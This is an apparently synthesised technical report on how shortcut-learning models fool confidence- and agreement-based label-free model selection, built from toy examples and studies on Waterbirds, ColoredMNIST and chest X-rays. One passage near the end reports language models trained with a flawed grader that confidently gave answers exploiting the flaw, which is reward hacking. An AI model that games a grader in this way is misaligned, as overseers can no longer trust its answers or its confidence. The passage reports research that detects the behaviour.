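# Shortcut models that fool confidence- and agreement-based model selection

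## What are label-free selection scores, and what is a shortcut model?

Label-free model selection is the practice of choosing among trained machine-learning models for new data that nobody has labelled. It relies on label-free scores, which are computed from the models' outputs on the new examples, sometimes with the help of older, labelled ones. Some scores measure how confident a model is in its predictions, and others measure how often models agree with one another. Both kinds can mislead when a model has learned a shortcut, which is a property of the input that was correlated with the right answer in the training data but isn't in the new data. For example, a model might recognise birds by the scenery behind them. Such a model can be confident and wrong, and other models with the same shortcut will agree with it, so it can outrank a better model.

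*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical case, in which someone wants to use an X-ray classifier on images from a different hospital. Suppose there are five such classifiers, all trained to detect pneumonia, and the second hospital needs to choose one. The images from the first hospital come with diagnoses and are the source data, meaning labelled data like the training data. The images from the second hospital have no diagnoses and are the target data, on which the chosen model has to work. Radiologists could label a sample of them, but that is expensive, and they would have to do it again whenever the images change.

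Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark with 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets, distinguish two things one might want from a score here. It can estimate the model's target accuracy as a number, or it can merely go up and down with that accuracy. Choosing a model takes only the second. A score that overstates every candidate by 20 points still picks the right one, as long as it puts them in the right order. The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models without ties it is

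$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by the score and its rank by true accuracy. It is 1 when the two orders coincide and −1 when one reverses the other.

The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier trials in which image networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. A token can predict the diagnosis very well in one set of hospitals and be useless elsewhere.

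### Shortcuts, groups and correlation shift

The standard dataset for studying this is Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

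The bird is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds on both source and target data. The background is the shortcut, which much of the literature calls a spurious feature. It predicts the label on source data but not reliably on target data. A shortcut model is one whose predictions follow the shortcut when the two conflict, so it classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird.

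A group is the set of examples that share one label and one shortcut value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for networks trained by empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, which minimises the average error on the source data.

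The average accuracy of 97.3% hides the failure because the failing group is tiny. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose a little over one percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the failure either, because the same networks classified every training image correctly.

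Training can lead a model to rely on the background because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the average error contains no term for the shortcut. If the shortcut correlates with the label and is the easier of the two features to learn, minimising the average error leads the model to use it.

Correlation shift is a change between source and target in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. In the Waterbirds test images, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land, so the share of images whose background matches the bird falls from 95% in training to 50%. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against landscapes, has a harsher shift, with a correlation that is positive in training and negative in testing. Yu and colleagues take the shift to its extreme by using only the worst group of Waterbirds, fixed in advance, as the target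 set, which leaves 642 images that all have the same label.

Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which just balancing the two classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds. The dataset is still useful because its makers controlled the background, so anyone can check whether a model uses the bird or the background.

### The scores

A model $f$ gives class $k$ probability $f_k(x)$ on input $x$. Its prediction $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence $c(x)=\max_k f_k(x)$ is that probability. $S$ is a set of $n_S$ source examples held out from training, $T$ is a set of $n_T$ target examples, and $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ is the model's accuracy on $S$.

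Average confidence is the mean confidence over the target examples, and it needs no labels of any kind:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x\in T} c(x).$$

Average confidence equals accuracy when a model is calibrated, meaning that the model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. However, Guillory and colleagues note that modern networks are often badly calibrated and that their average confidence on shifted data tends to exceed their accuracy.

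Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes. It needs no labels either, and a low value means high confidence:

$$H_T=-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x\in T}\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x).$$

Difference of confidences, the proposal of Guillory and colleagues, starts from source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target:

$$\mathrm{DoC}_T=\mathrm{Acc}_S-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T).$$

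If a model is 90% accurate on source data and its average confidence falls from 95% on source data to 85% on target data, its estimated target accuracy is 80%. Overconfidence cancels out if it is equally large on both datasets. The formula needs source labels to compute $\mathrm{Acc}_S$. Guillory and colleagues also used the drop in confidence as input to a regression fitted on other shifted datasets, but this needs labels for those datasets too.

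Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It uses source labels to set a threshold $t$, then counts the target examples that reach it:

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbb{1}[c(x)\ge t]=\mathrm{Acc}_S,\qquad \mathrm{ATC}_T=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}[c(x)\ge t].$$

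If the model is right on 90% of the source examples, $t$ is the confidence level that 90% of them reach. If only 70% of the target examples reach $t$, the estimated target accuracy is 70%. Garg and colleagues also tried the method with negative entropy in place of $c(x)$.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of target examples on which two models give different predictions, and it needs no labels:

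$$\mathrm{Dis}_T(f,f')=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x)\neq \hat y'(x)].$$

Agreement, $\mathrm{Agr}_T$, is one minus the disagreement. The version that Garg and colleagues use for comparison trains the same network twice with different random choices and uses the disagreement between the two copies to estimate their error.

Agreement-on-the-line uses a whole collection of models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted the target accuracy of many neural networks against their source accuracy, and the target agreement of many pairs against their source agreement. Where the accuracies fell on a straight line, the agreements did as well, and the two lines nearly coincided. So one can fit the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ on agreements, which takes no labels, and then apply them to source accuracy, which does:

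$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Agr}_T(f,f')\big)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Agr}_S(f,f')\big)+b,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T(f)=\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(f))+b\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and makes the points lie closer to a straight line. On small photographs of objects with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239 for agreement, and 0.834 and −0.228 for accuracy. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 88% and the accuracy line gives 87%. On images of cancer tissue, neither the agreement points nor the accuracy points formed a line. Baek and colleagues propose treating a poor fit among the agreement points, which can be checked without target labels, as a warning that source accuracy does not predict target accuracy.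 Because the same line is used for every candidate, the estimates rank the models in the order of their source accuracy whenever the slope is positive.

Yu and colleagues compare ten scores, and most of those not described above use similar information. The nuclear norm of the prediction matrix, for example, is high when a model is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes. Neighbourhood invariance measures how consistently a model labels slightly altered copies of the same input.

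Difference of confidences, ATC and agreement-on-the-line use source labels only to compute source accuracy, so a shortcut's effect on that accuracy matters a good deal. A shortcut can either raise or lower it.

### Two small examples

The clean-label example adapts a toy model of Garg and colleagues. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The core value is $y\cdot u$, where $u$ is uniform between 0.1 and 1.1, so the sign of the core value always gives the label. The shortcut $s$ is also +1 or −1. It equals $y$ in 90% of source cases and in 10% of target cases, whatever the value of $u$. The model computes a logit $z$ and turns it into a probability:

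$$z=10\,(y u+r s),\qquad P(\text{label}=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $r$ is the weight of the shortcut relative to the core feature. A logit of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a logit of 5 gives 99.3%, and a negative logit makes the model predict −1.

The core model ($r=0$) ignores the shortcut and is always right. The mixed model ($r=0.6$) is always right when the shortcut matches the label. When they conflict, it is right only if $u$ exceeds 0.6, which happens half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% on the source and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% on the target. The shortcut model ($r=2$) always follows the shortcut, because $u$ is always well below 2. It is right exactly when the shortcut matches the label, which happens in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases.

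Training can produce the second or third model even though the first is perfect. Garg and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Nagarajan and others showing that a linear classifier trained on a finite sample typically puts some weight on the shortcut, even though the core feature alone would be enough.

The noisy-label example follows ColoredMNIST, a benchmark that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. Its images are handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, and each image is then coloured red or green based on its final label. The colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test data. Standard training gave a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test. Because of the flipped labels, the best possible model that ignores colour would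 score 75% on both. A network trained on grey images came close, with 73.5% and 73.0%.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the benchmark to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and the noisy-label example uses the same two bits with a single source. Shape matches the label in 75% of both source and target cases. Colour matches it in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases. The two bits are independent given the label. The shape model always assigns probability 0.75 to the label indicated by shape, and the colour model always assigns 0.9 to the label indicated by colour, as each would learn from source data. A model that weighed both bits correctly would still predict the same labels as the colour model on source data, because colour favours its label by 9 to 1 and shape only by 3 to 1.

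| Example | Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | core ($r=0$) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label | mixed ($r=0.6$) | 95% | 55% | 50% |
| Clean-label | shortcut ($r=2$) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Noisy-label | shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Noisy-label | colour | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the clean-label example, the more a model relies on the shortcut, the lower its accuracy on the labelled source data, so picking the model with the best source accuracy gives the right one. In the noisy-label example, the shortcut raises source accuracy by 15 points, so the same rule picks the colour model. If a score starts from source accuracy, the better model is therefore initially ahead in the first example and behind in the second.

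A real dataset can resemble the second case even if its labels are clean, as they are in Waterbirds, where the bird's species determines the label. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds to minimise the error of its worst group, and stopped early, it reached 86.0% accuracy on that group and 93.2% on average. Standard training reached 60.0% on the worst group but 97.3% on average. Its average was probably higher because networks recognise birds imperfectly, so the background still helps them on source data.

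Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate target accuracy for every kind of shift. Source labels and target inputs determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift fixes how labels depend on inputs in the target data. In the noisy-label example, shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of source cases and 30% of target cases, and this drop is the only change visible in the unlabelled data. The unlabelled data would look exactly the same for a different target in which colour still matched the label in 90% of cases but shape matched in only 25%. On that target, the colour model would score 90% and the shape model 25%. Every label-free score ranks the models the same way for both targets, so a score that picks the right model for one picks the wrong model for the other. In the clean-label example, too, the unlabelled data would look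 the same if the core value changed sign and the shortcut stayed reliable.

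## Why does a shortcut model stay confident when its shortcut misleads?

A model's confidence depends on the size of its logit, and a shortcut contributes to the logit whether or not it still predicts the label. In the clean-label example, a target case with label +1 might have a core value of 0.5 and a shortcut value of −1. The shortcut model ($r=2$) computes a logit of 10 × (0.5 − 2) = −15, so it gives the wrong label a probability above 99.9999%.

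The target data contain the same kinds of input as the source data, but in different proportions. For example, a core value of 0.5 with a shortcut value of −1 also occurs in the source data, among the 10% of cases where the two conflict. Similarly, in Waterbirds, a gull in a forest is rare in training, but the forest looks like any other forest and pushes the logit towards "landbird" as usual.

How strongly a real network relies on the shortcut varies with the training data and the shortcut's complexity. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained small image networks to recognise coloured digits and varied how often each colour went with its digit class. As the correlation rose, the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits, carried more information about colour and less about the digit, and worst-group accuracy fell. *Reproducibility study on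 how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks relied almost exclusively on shortcuts as simple as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark. A model whose logit comes almost entirely from the shortcut is therefore realistic.

### Average confidence and entropy on the two examples

In the clean-label example, the size of the core model's logit is uniform between 1 and 11, on source and target alike. Its average confidence is therefore

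$$\frac{1}{10}\int_{1}^{11}\frac{dz}{1+e^{-z}}=0.969.$$

The shortcut model's logit has a size of at least 9 even when the shortcut conflicts with the label, so its average confidence rounds to 100%. The mixed model ($r=0.6$) has logits of at least 7 when the shortcut matches the label, so its confidence is practically 100%. When they conflict, the size of its logit is uniform between 0 and 5, and its average confidence is 86.3%. Conflicts make up 90% of target cases, so its average confidence across all target cases is 87.6%.

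One more model in the noisy-label example weighs both bits correctly for the source data. When colour and shape agree, their odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1 multiply to 27 to 1, so the model's confidence is 96.4%. When they conflict, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of colour, so its confidence is 75%. This model always predicts the label that colour indicates, and no model that sees only these two bits can be more accurate on the source.

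| Example | Model | Average confidence on target | Entropy on target | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | core ($r=0$) | 96.9% | 0.099 | 100% |
| Clean-label | mixed ($r=0.6$) | 87.6% | 0.288 | 55% |
| Clean-label | shortcut ($r=2$) | 100.0% | 0.0001 | 10% |
| Noisy-label | shape | 75.0% | 0.562 | 75% |
| Noisy-label | combined | 81.4% | 0.440 | 10% |
| Noisy-label | colour | 90.0% | 0.325 | 10% |

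Both scores rank the worst clean-label model first, and their rank correlation with true accuracy is −0.5. In the noisy-label example, they rank the shape model last, although it is the only one of the three with accuracy above 10%.

Average confidence gets one comparison right, ranking the mixed model below the core model. As $r$ rises from 0, target confidence falls from 96.9% to a low of about 88% near $r=0.6$, where the two features come closest to cancelling on conflicting cases. It then rises, passing the core model's confidence at about $r=1.2$. By that point the model follows the shortcut in every case and its target accuracy is 10%. A drop in confidence can therefore reveal moderate reliance on the shortcut, but a model that relies on it completely shows no such drop.

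Calibrating a shortcut model on source data would not fix its overconfidence on the target, because the combined model is already perfectly calibrated on the source. Shape and colour agree in 70% of source cases, where the model is right 96.4% of the time, and conflict in the other 30%, where it is right 75% of the time. Both figures equal its confidence. On the target, its confidence is the same, but it is right in only 25% of cases where shape and colour agree and 3.6% of cases where they conflict.

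Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the same effect in chest X-rays. The task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the shortcut is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. In the training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the images with pneumothorax and 25% of the images without pneumothorax. Standard training tends to calibrate a model separately for images with and without a drain, to the disease rate of each group in training. If those rates are 75% and 25%, the predicted probabilities average 75% and 25%. On a test set where the disease is equally common in both groups, the probabilities are too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without one.

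Kina and Petersen observed this pattern in a classifier trained on top of a frozen MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model for medical images. They measure confidence as the probability of disease, so they call the model underconfident on images without a drain. But when that probability is too low, the model is usually also too confident in the answer "no pneumothorax". Average confidence, as this report defines it, will therefore tend to overstate accuracy in both sets.

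They also tested whether the network had learned anything about the disease itself. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random diseased image receives a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard network's AUROC was 0.995 on images where relying on the drain gave the right answer and 0.23 on images where it gave the wrong one. They then recalibrated the outputs separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both, and the AUROC became 0.73 on both sets. The network hadn't changed, so it must already have contained usable information about the disease. The test sets were small (100 images), and most of the drain labels in one of the two datasets came from another classifier.

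In theory, the same correction works for the combined model. Dividing its odds by colour's 9 to 1 leaves shape's 3 to 1, which are exactly the shape model's odds. However, Kina and Petersen's correction requires labelled validation data for each shortcut value and information about whether each new image shows a drain. A person choosing among models with only unlabelled images has neither.

### Confident errors in the worst group

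An early measurement on real datasets comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise, which should improve accuracy if confident predictions are more often right. They tested this with standard training on five datasets with known shortcuts:

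| Dataset | What the model predicts | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos of celebrities) | hair colour | gender |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lung | a support device, such as a chest tube |
| CivilComments (online comments) | toxicity | mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | whether one sentence follows from the other | negation words |

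An example's margin is the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Confidence here means half the absolute value of the logit, so it isn't capped at 100%. On every dataset tested, margins tended to be lower in the worst group than overall, and the worst group had disproportionately many confident errors.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. But worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, so the model was more likely to be wrong in that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI it rose steadily, from 65% when the model answered every example to 75% when it answered half, while accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues got similar results with a different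 confidence measure, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The failing group can also be the one that matters most. In CheXpert-device, it consists of patients who have fluid around the lung but no device, some of whom may be undiagnosed and untreated.

Jones and colleagues use a theorem about margin distributions to explain why raising the confidence threshold can either improve or worsen accuracy on the remaining predictions. The theorem covers distributions, such as bell curves and uniform distributions, that are symmetric around their mean and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. For all such distributions, raising the threshold always improves accuracy if the model starts at 50% or better, and always worsens it if the model starts below 50%. A bell curve centred below zero has a thinner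 tail on the positive side, so each increase in the threshold removes a larger fraction of the correct predictions than of the errors.

The clean-label example shows this with $r=0.8$. When the shortcut conflicts with the label, the logit in favour of the true label is uniform between −7 and 3, so the model is right 30% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the logit is smaller than 2 in size (confidence below 88%), it keeps the correct predictions between 2 and 3 and the errors between −7 and −2, so its accuracy on conflicting cases drops to one in six, or 17%. But its average accuracy on source data rises from 93% to 95%, because half of the cases it skips are errors, compared with 7% of all source cases.

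The theorem fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was below 50% before the model abstained on any examples. It doesn't cover the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where accuracy started above 50% but the margins were skewed to the left. Accuracy in those two groups rose and then fell as the models abstained more.

Jones and colleagues tested whether abstaining treated groups evenly. For each threshold, they built a comparison with the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real model, but spread over the examples without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group than this comparison, even where abstaining helped.

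They then trained new models to minimise the loss of the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues had done on Waterbirds. The worst group's margins resembled the overall margins, and worst-group accuracy improved consistently as the models abstained more, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. This training requires knowing the group of every training example. The results also suggest that confidence becomes useful within a group once the model no longer fails there, so the meaning of a confidence score depends on how the model was trained. Two models with the same average confidence may have very different accuracies if only one relied on the shortcut.

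Jones and colleagues measured confidence within single models and didn't use it to choose between them, but their work bears fairly directly on model selection. If the target data come mostly from the group that was rare in training, confident errors raise average confidence as if they were successes. Yu and colleagues do find that label-free scores fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, but not on subsets of a similar benchmark that lack those correlations.

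### What entropy cannot distinguish

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) gives a more formal account. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled target data, usually by adjusting its weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. Many methods update only on examples whose predictions already have low entropy, on the assumption that those predictions are probably right.

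The paper describes each input $x$ by a list of hidden factors $v(x)$, with values between 0 and 1, and groups them by how they correlate with the label. Core features, such as the shape of a bird, correlate positively with the label in both training and test data. Shortcuts, such as the background, correlate positively only in training, and at test time their correlation is zero or negative. The model is linear, with logit $z=\theta\cdot v(x)$ for label +1 against −1.

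An update that lowers the entropy of $x$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction $\hat y\,v(x)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Write $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the average factors of the target examples with each label. The gap between the average logits of the two classes then changes in proportion to

$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(m_+-m_-).$$

If this quantity is negative, the update pushes the two classes closer together, and the paper calls the example harmful. When the model confidently labels an example +1, the logit is large, so the example must contain a good deal of the factors with positive weights, which are the core features and the shortcuts. The core features add to the quantity above, while the shortcuts reduce it or leave it unchanged. If the shortcuts reduce it by more than the core features add, the example is harmful, no matter how low its entropy is.

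Entropy can't detect this because it depends only on the total $\theta\cdot v(x)$. Suppose a model gives a weight of 10 to both the bird and the background. An image with a clear waterbird and a neutral background has a logit of 10, and so does an image with a lake and no recognisable bird, so both have the same entropy. The proposition is about which examples damage a linear model during adaptation, not directly about which predictions are wrong. But the same reasoning applies to wrong predictions, because you can't tell from the total which features produced it.

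The paper also found that, in the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of examples with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps showed that the most confident predictions relied mainly on the bird when they were right and relatively more on the background when they were wrong. Adapting the model with low-entropy examples lowered its worst-group accuracy.

Entropy does better in some settings. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) examines segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, on Waterbirds and on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The networks often outlined the animal correctly but gave it the wrong name. In one network, the share of animal pixels with these swapped labels rose from 5.7% to 12.6% when the correlation between bird and background in training went from 50% to 95%. The researchers sorted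 the images into ten equal sets by the entropy of the choice between the two animals. Swaps were almost absent from the low-entropy sets and rose sharply in the highest one. Under the stronger correlation, they also appeared in sets with lower entropy.

The clean-label models suggest why both findings can hold. When the shortcut matches the label in half of the test cases, as in the balanced test sets of Achara and colleagues, the mixed model's average confidence is 86% on its errors and 95% on its correct predictions, so low confidence is a sign of error. The shortcut model's confidence is about 100% on both. The segmentation networks labelled at least 83% of the animal pixels correctly on Waterbirds, so they are more like the mixed model. A warning that works on such a model can't be relied on to rank it against a model that follows the shortcut completely.

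Changing the input and watching the prediction can help separate cases where the shortcut misleads from cases where it works. The method proposed in the test-time adaptation paper distorts the object, for instance by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If it hardly falls, the object's shape probably wasn't the reason for the prediction. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed perturbation to the training images of a network trained on Waterbirds. By the end of training, the loss, and therefore the network's probability for the right label, no longer distinguished images that fit the shortcut from images that conflict with it. However, the perturbation flipped predictions far more often on the conflicting images. The network had fitted those training images individually, so the same test may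 behave differently on new images.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on large and varied data weakens some shortcuts, but it doesn't make confidence trustworthy. One example is CLIP, which learned from captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions. *From What to How* (2025) looked for images that CLIP confidently misclassified and traced the errors to parts of the network. It found over 220 failures of four kinds, including spurious visual cues, writing inside the image and ambiguous words such as "crane". CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers but did worse on ambiguity and writing, and larger versions were better overall. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that the usual confidence of such models separates right from wrong predictions poorly. Also comparing images with reference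 images separated them better, including on Waterbirds, provided that the reference and test images came from similar data.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. "The professor recommended the bankers" appears inside "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", but doesn't follow from it. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 95.8% on such pairs when the shortcut gave the right answer and 73.5% when it didn't. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 scored 99.7% and 6.0%. When asked for a confidence percentage, the models generally reported figures well above their accuracy, and the overconfidence was especially clear on datasets with shortcuts. These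 models date from 2023, and a model's stated percentage may differ from the probability it computes.

Newer work measures the model's computed probabilities while it is still reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen language models on mathematics problems with a flawed automatic grader, which accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. At each step of the written reasoning, they measured the entropy of the model's distribution over possible answers. Wrong answers that exploited the flaw had lower entropy than correct answers, and so higher confidence, from an early stage. Ranking responses by their confidence over the whole reasoning separated the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in mathematics. On programming problems with a similar flaw, the AUROC for one model was 0.77. Asking that model whether its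 answer would pass, or for a confidence score, gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57, which is close to guessing.

In this experiment, the model was more confident in its responses that exploited the grader than in its correct ones, so a rule that preferred the more confident response would usually have chosen the wrong one. The difference was clearest early in the reasoning, before confidence in the correct answers had caught up. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a related pattern without a planted flaw. On four benchmarks, responses in which the model was confident too early had more gaps in their logic than responses in which its confidence grew with the reasoning.

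## When does a confidence threshold set on source data catch the failure?

If a model gives the core feature any weight, its logit is smaller when that feature conflicts with the shortcut than when the two agree. Average confidence reflects this difference poorly. The mixed model's average confidence falls by only 11 points from source to target, while its accuracy falls by 40. ATC uses source accuracy to set the confidence threshold below which a prediction counts as an error, and in the clean-label example its estimate of target accuracy is exactly right for all three models.

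### ATC on the clean-label models

Confidence rises with the size of the logit, so a threshold on $|z|/10$ is equivalent to a threshold on confidence and is easier to follow. For the mixed model ($r=0.6$), $|z|/10$ is $u+0.6$ when the shortcut matches the label, so it is at least 0.7. When they conflict, it is $|u-0.6|$, which is uniform between 0 and 0.5.

The mixed model gets 5% of source cases wrong, so ATC sets its threshold where 5% of source cases fall below it. Conflicting cases make up 10% of the source, so half of them must fall below the threshold, which puts it at 0.25 (a confidence of 92.4%). Conflicting cases make up 90% of the target, and half of them still fall below 0.25. That is 45% of all target cases, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 55%, which is the true accuracy.

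ATC gets this total right without identifying which predictions are wrong. The model errs on a conflicting case when $u$ is below 0.6, but ATC counts an error when $u$ is between 0.35 and 0.85. ATC therefore counts a quarter of the conflicting cases as correct when they are confident errors, and another quarter as errors when they are low-confidence correct predictions. It does no better than chance on individual conflicting cases, but the two kinds of miscount cancel. Garg and colleagues give the general condition for ATC to work, which is that the two kinds must balance on the target as they do on the source.

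ATC correctly estimates that the shortcut model ($r=2$) has 10% accuracy on the target, even though the model's average confidence rounds to 100% on both datasets. Its $|z|/10$ is between 2.1 and 3.1 when the shortcut matches the label and between 0.9 and 1.9 when it doesn't. Source accuracy is 90%, so the threshold falls in the gap between 1.9 and 2.1. On the target, 90% of cases lie below the gap, which gives the 10% estimate. However, the confidences at the two edges of the gap differ by less than one part in a hundred million. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so in practice one would have to set the threshold on the logit.

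### The theorem

For the toy model that the clean-label example adapts, Garg and colleagues prove that ATC correctly estimates the target accuracy of any linear classifier that puts a positive weight, however small, on the core feature. This holds no matter how often the shortcut matches the label in the target data.

To prove this, suppose the classifier also has a positive weight on the shortcut. When the shortcut matches the label, both features push the logit the right way, so the classifier is never wrong. Every error is therefore a conflicting case and has a smaller logit than any matching case. A threshold high enough to reach the matching cases would have every error and some correct predictions below it, which is more cases than there are errors. So the threshold must lie below all the matching cases.

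Let $p$ be the share of source cases in which the shortcut matches the label, $e$ the error rate among conflicting cases, and $q$ the share of conflicting cases below the threshold. ATC chooses the threshold so that

$$(1-p)\,q=(1-p)\,e,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad q=e.$$

If the share of matching cases on the target is $p'$, ATC's estimate of the error is $(1-p')\,q$ and the true error is $(1-p')\,e$. These are equal because $q = e$. This assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of matching and conflicting cases, not the cases within each group.

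With a finite source sample, the estimate is only approximately right. For $n$ source examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem bounds its error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,(1-p)}},$$

provided that $n$ is at least $2\log(4/\delta)/(1-p)^2$. With 10,000 source examples and a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, the estimate is within 7 points of the truth with 95% probability. If the shortcut matches 95% of the time, the margin grows to 10 points. Only the conflicting source examples help to place the threshold, so the bound becomes useless if the shortcut never fails on source data.

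### Difference of confidences

Difference of confidences uses the same information but assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. For the mixed model, subtracting the 11-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy of 95% gives an estimate of 84%, but the true accuracy is 55%. The model's average confidence is about 14 points lower on conflicting cases than on matching ones, while its accuracy is 50 points lower. The shortcut model's confidence doesn't visibly drop, so its estimate stays at its source accuracy of 90%.

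| Example | Model | True target accuracy | ATC | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | core ($r=0$) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label | mixed ($r=0.6$) | 55% | 55% | 84% |
| Clean-label | shortcut ($r=2$) | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Noisy-label | shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Noisy-label | combined | 10% | 77% | 81% |
| Noisy-label | colour | 10% | 90% | 90% |

On the clean-label models, difference of confidences has a rank correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy, compared with −0.5 for average confidence and 1 for ATC. It correctly picks the core model because that model has the highest source accuracy in this example, but it ranks the shortcut model above the mixed one.

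The regression that Guillory and colleagues propose could correct the estimate for the mixed model. That model loses about 3.6 points of accuracy for every point of confidence it loses, however often the shortcut matches the label, so fitting the regression to labelled datasets with different shortcut correlations would give the right slope. Datasets with blur or noise would generally give a different slope. The shortcut model's confidence drops too little for a regression to be useful in practice.

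### Where the threshold fails

The theorem requires the core feature to be as strong on the target as on the source. Garg and colleagues show in a simulation that ATC overestimates accuracy when the core feature's range shrinks. The range could shrink at a hospital that sees patients earlier in their illness, when the signs on the X-ray are fainter.

In the clean-label example, suppose $u$ ranges only from 0.1 to 0.6 on the target. The mixed model then gets every conflicting case wrong, because $u$ never exceeds 0.6, and its true accuracy is 10%. But the distance between $u$ and 0.6 is still uniform between 0 and 0.5, so half of the conflicting cases fall below the threshold and ATC still estimates 55%. ATC's only mistake is now counting confident errors as correct, and there are no low-confidence correct predictions to offset them.

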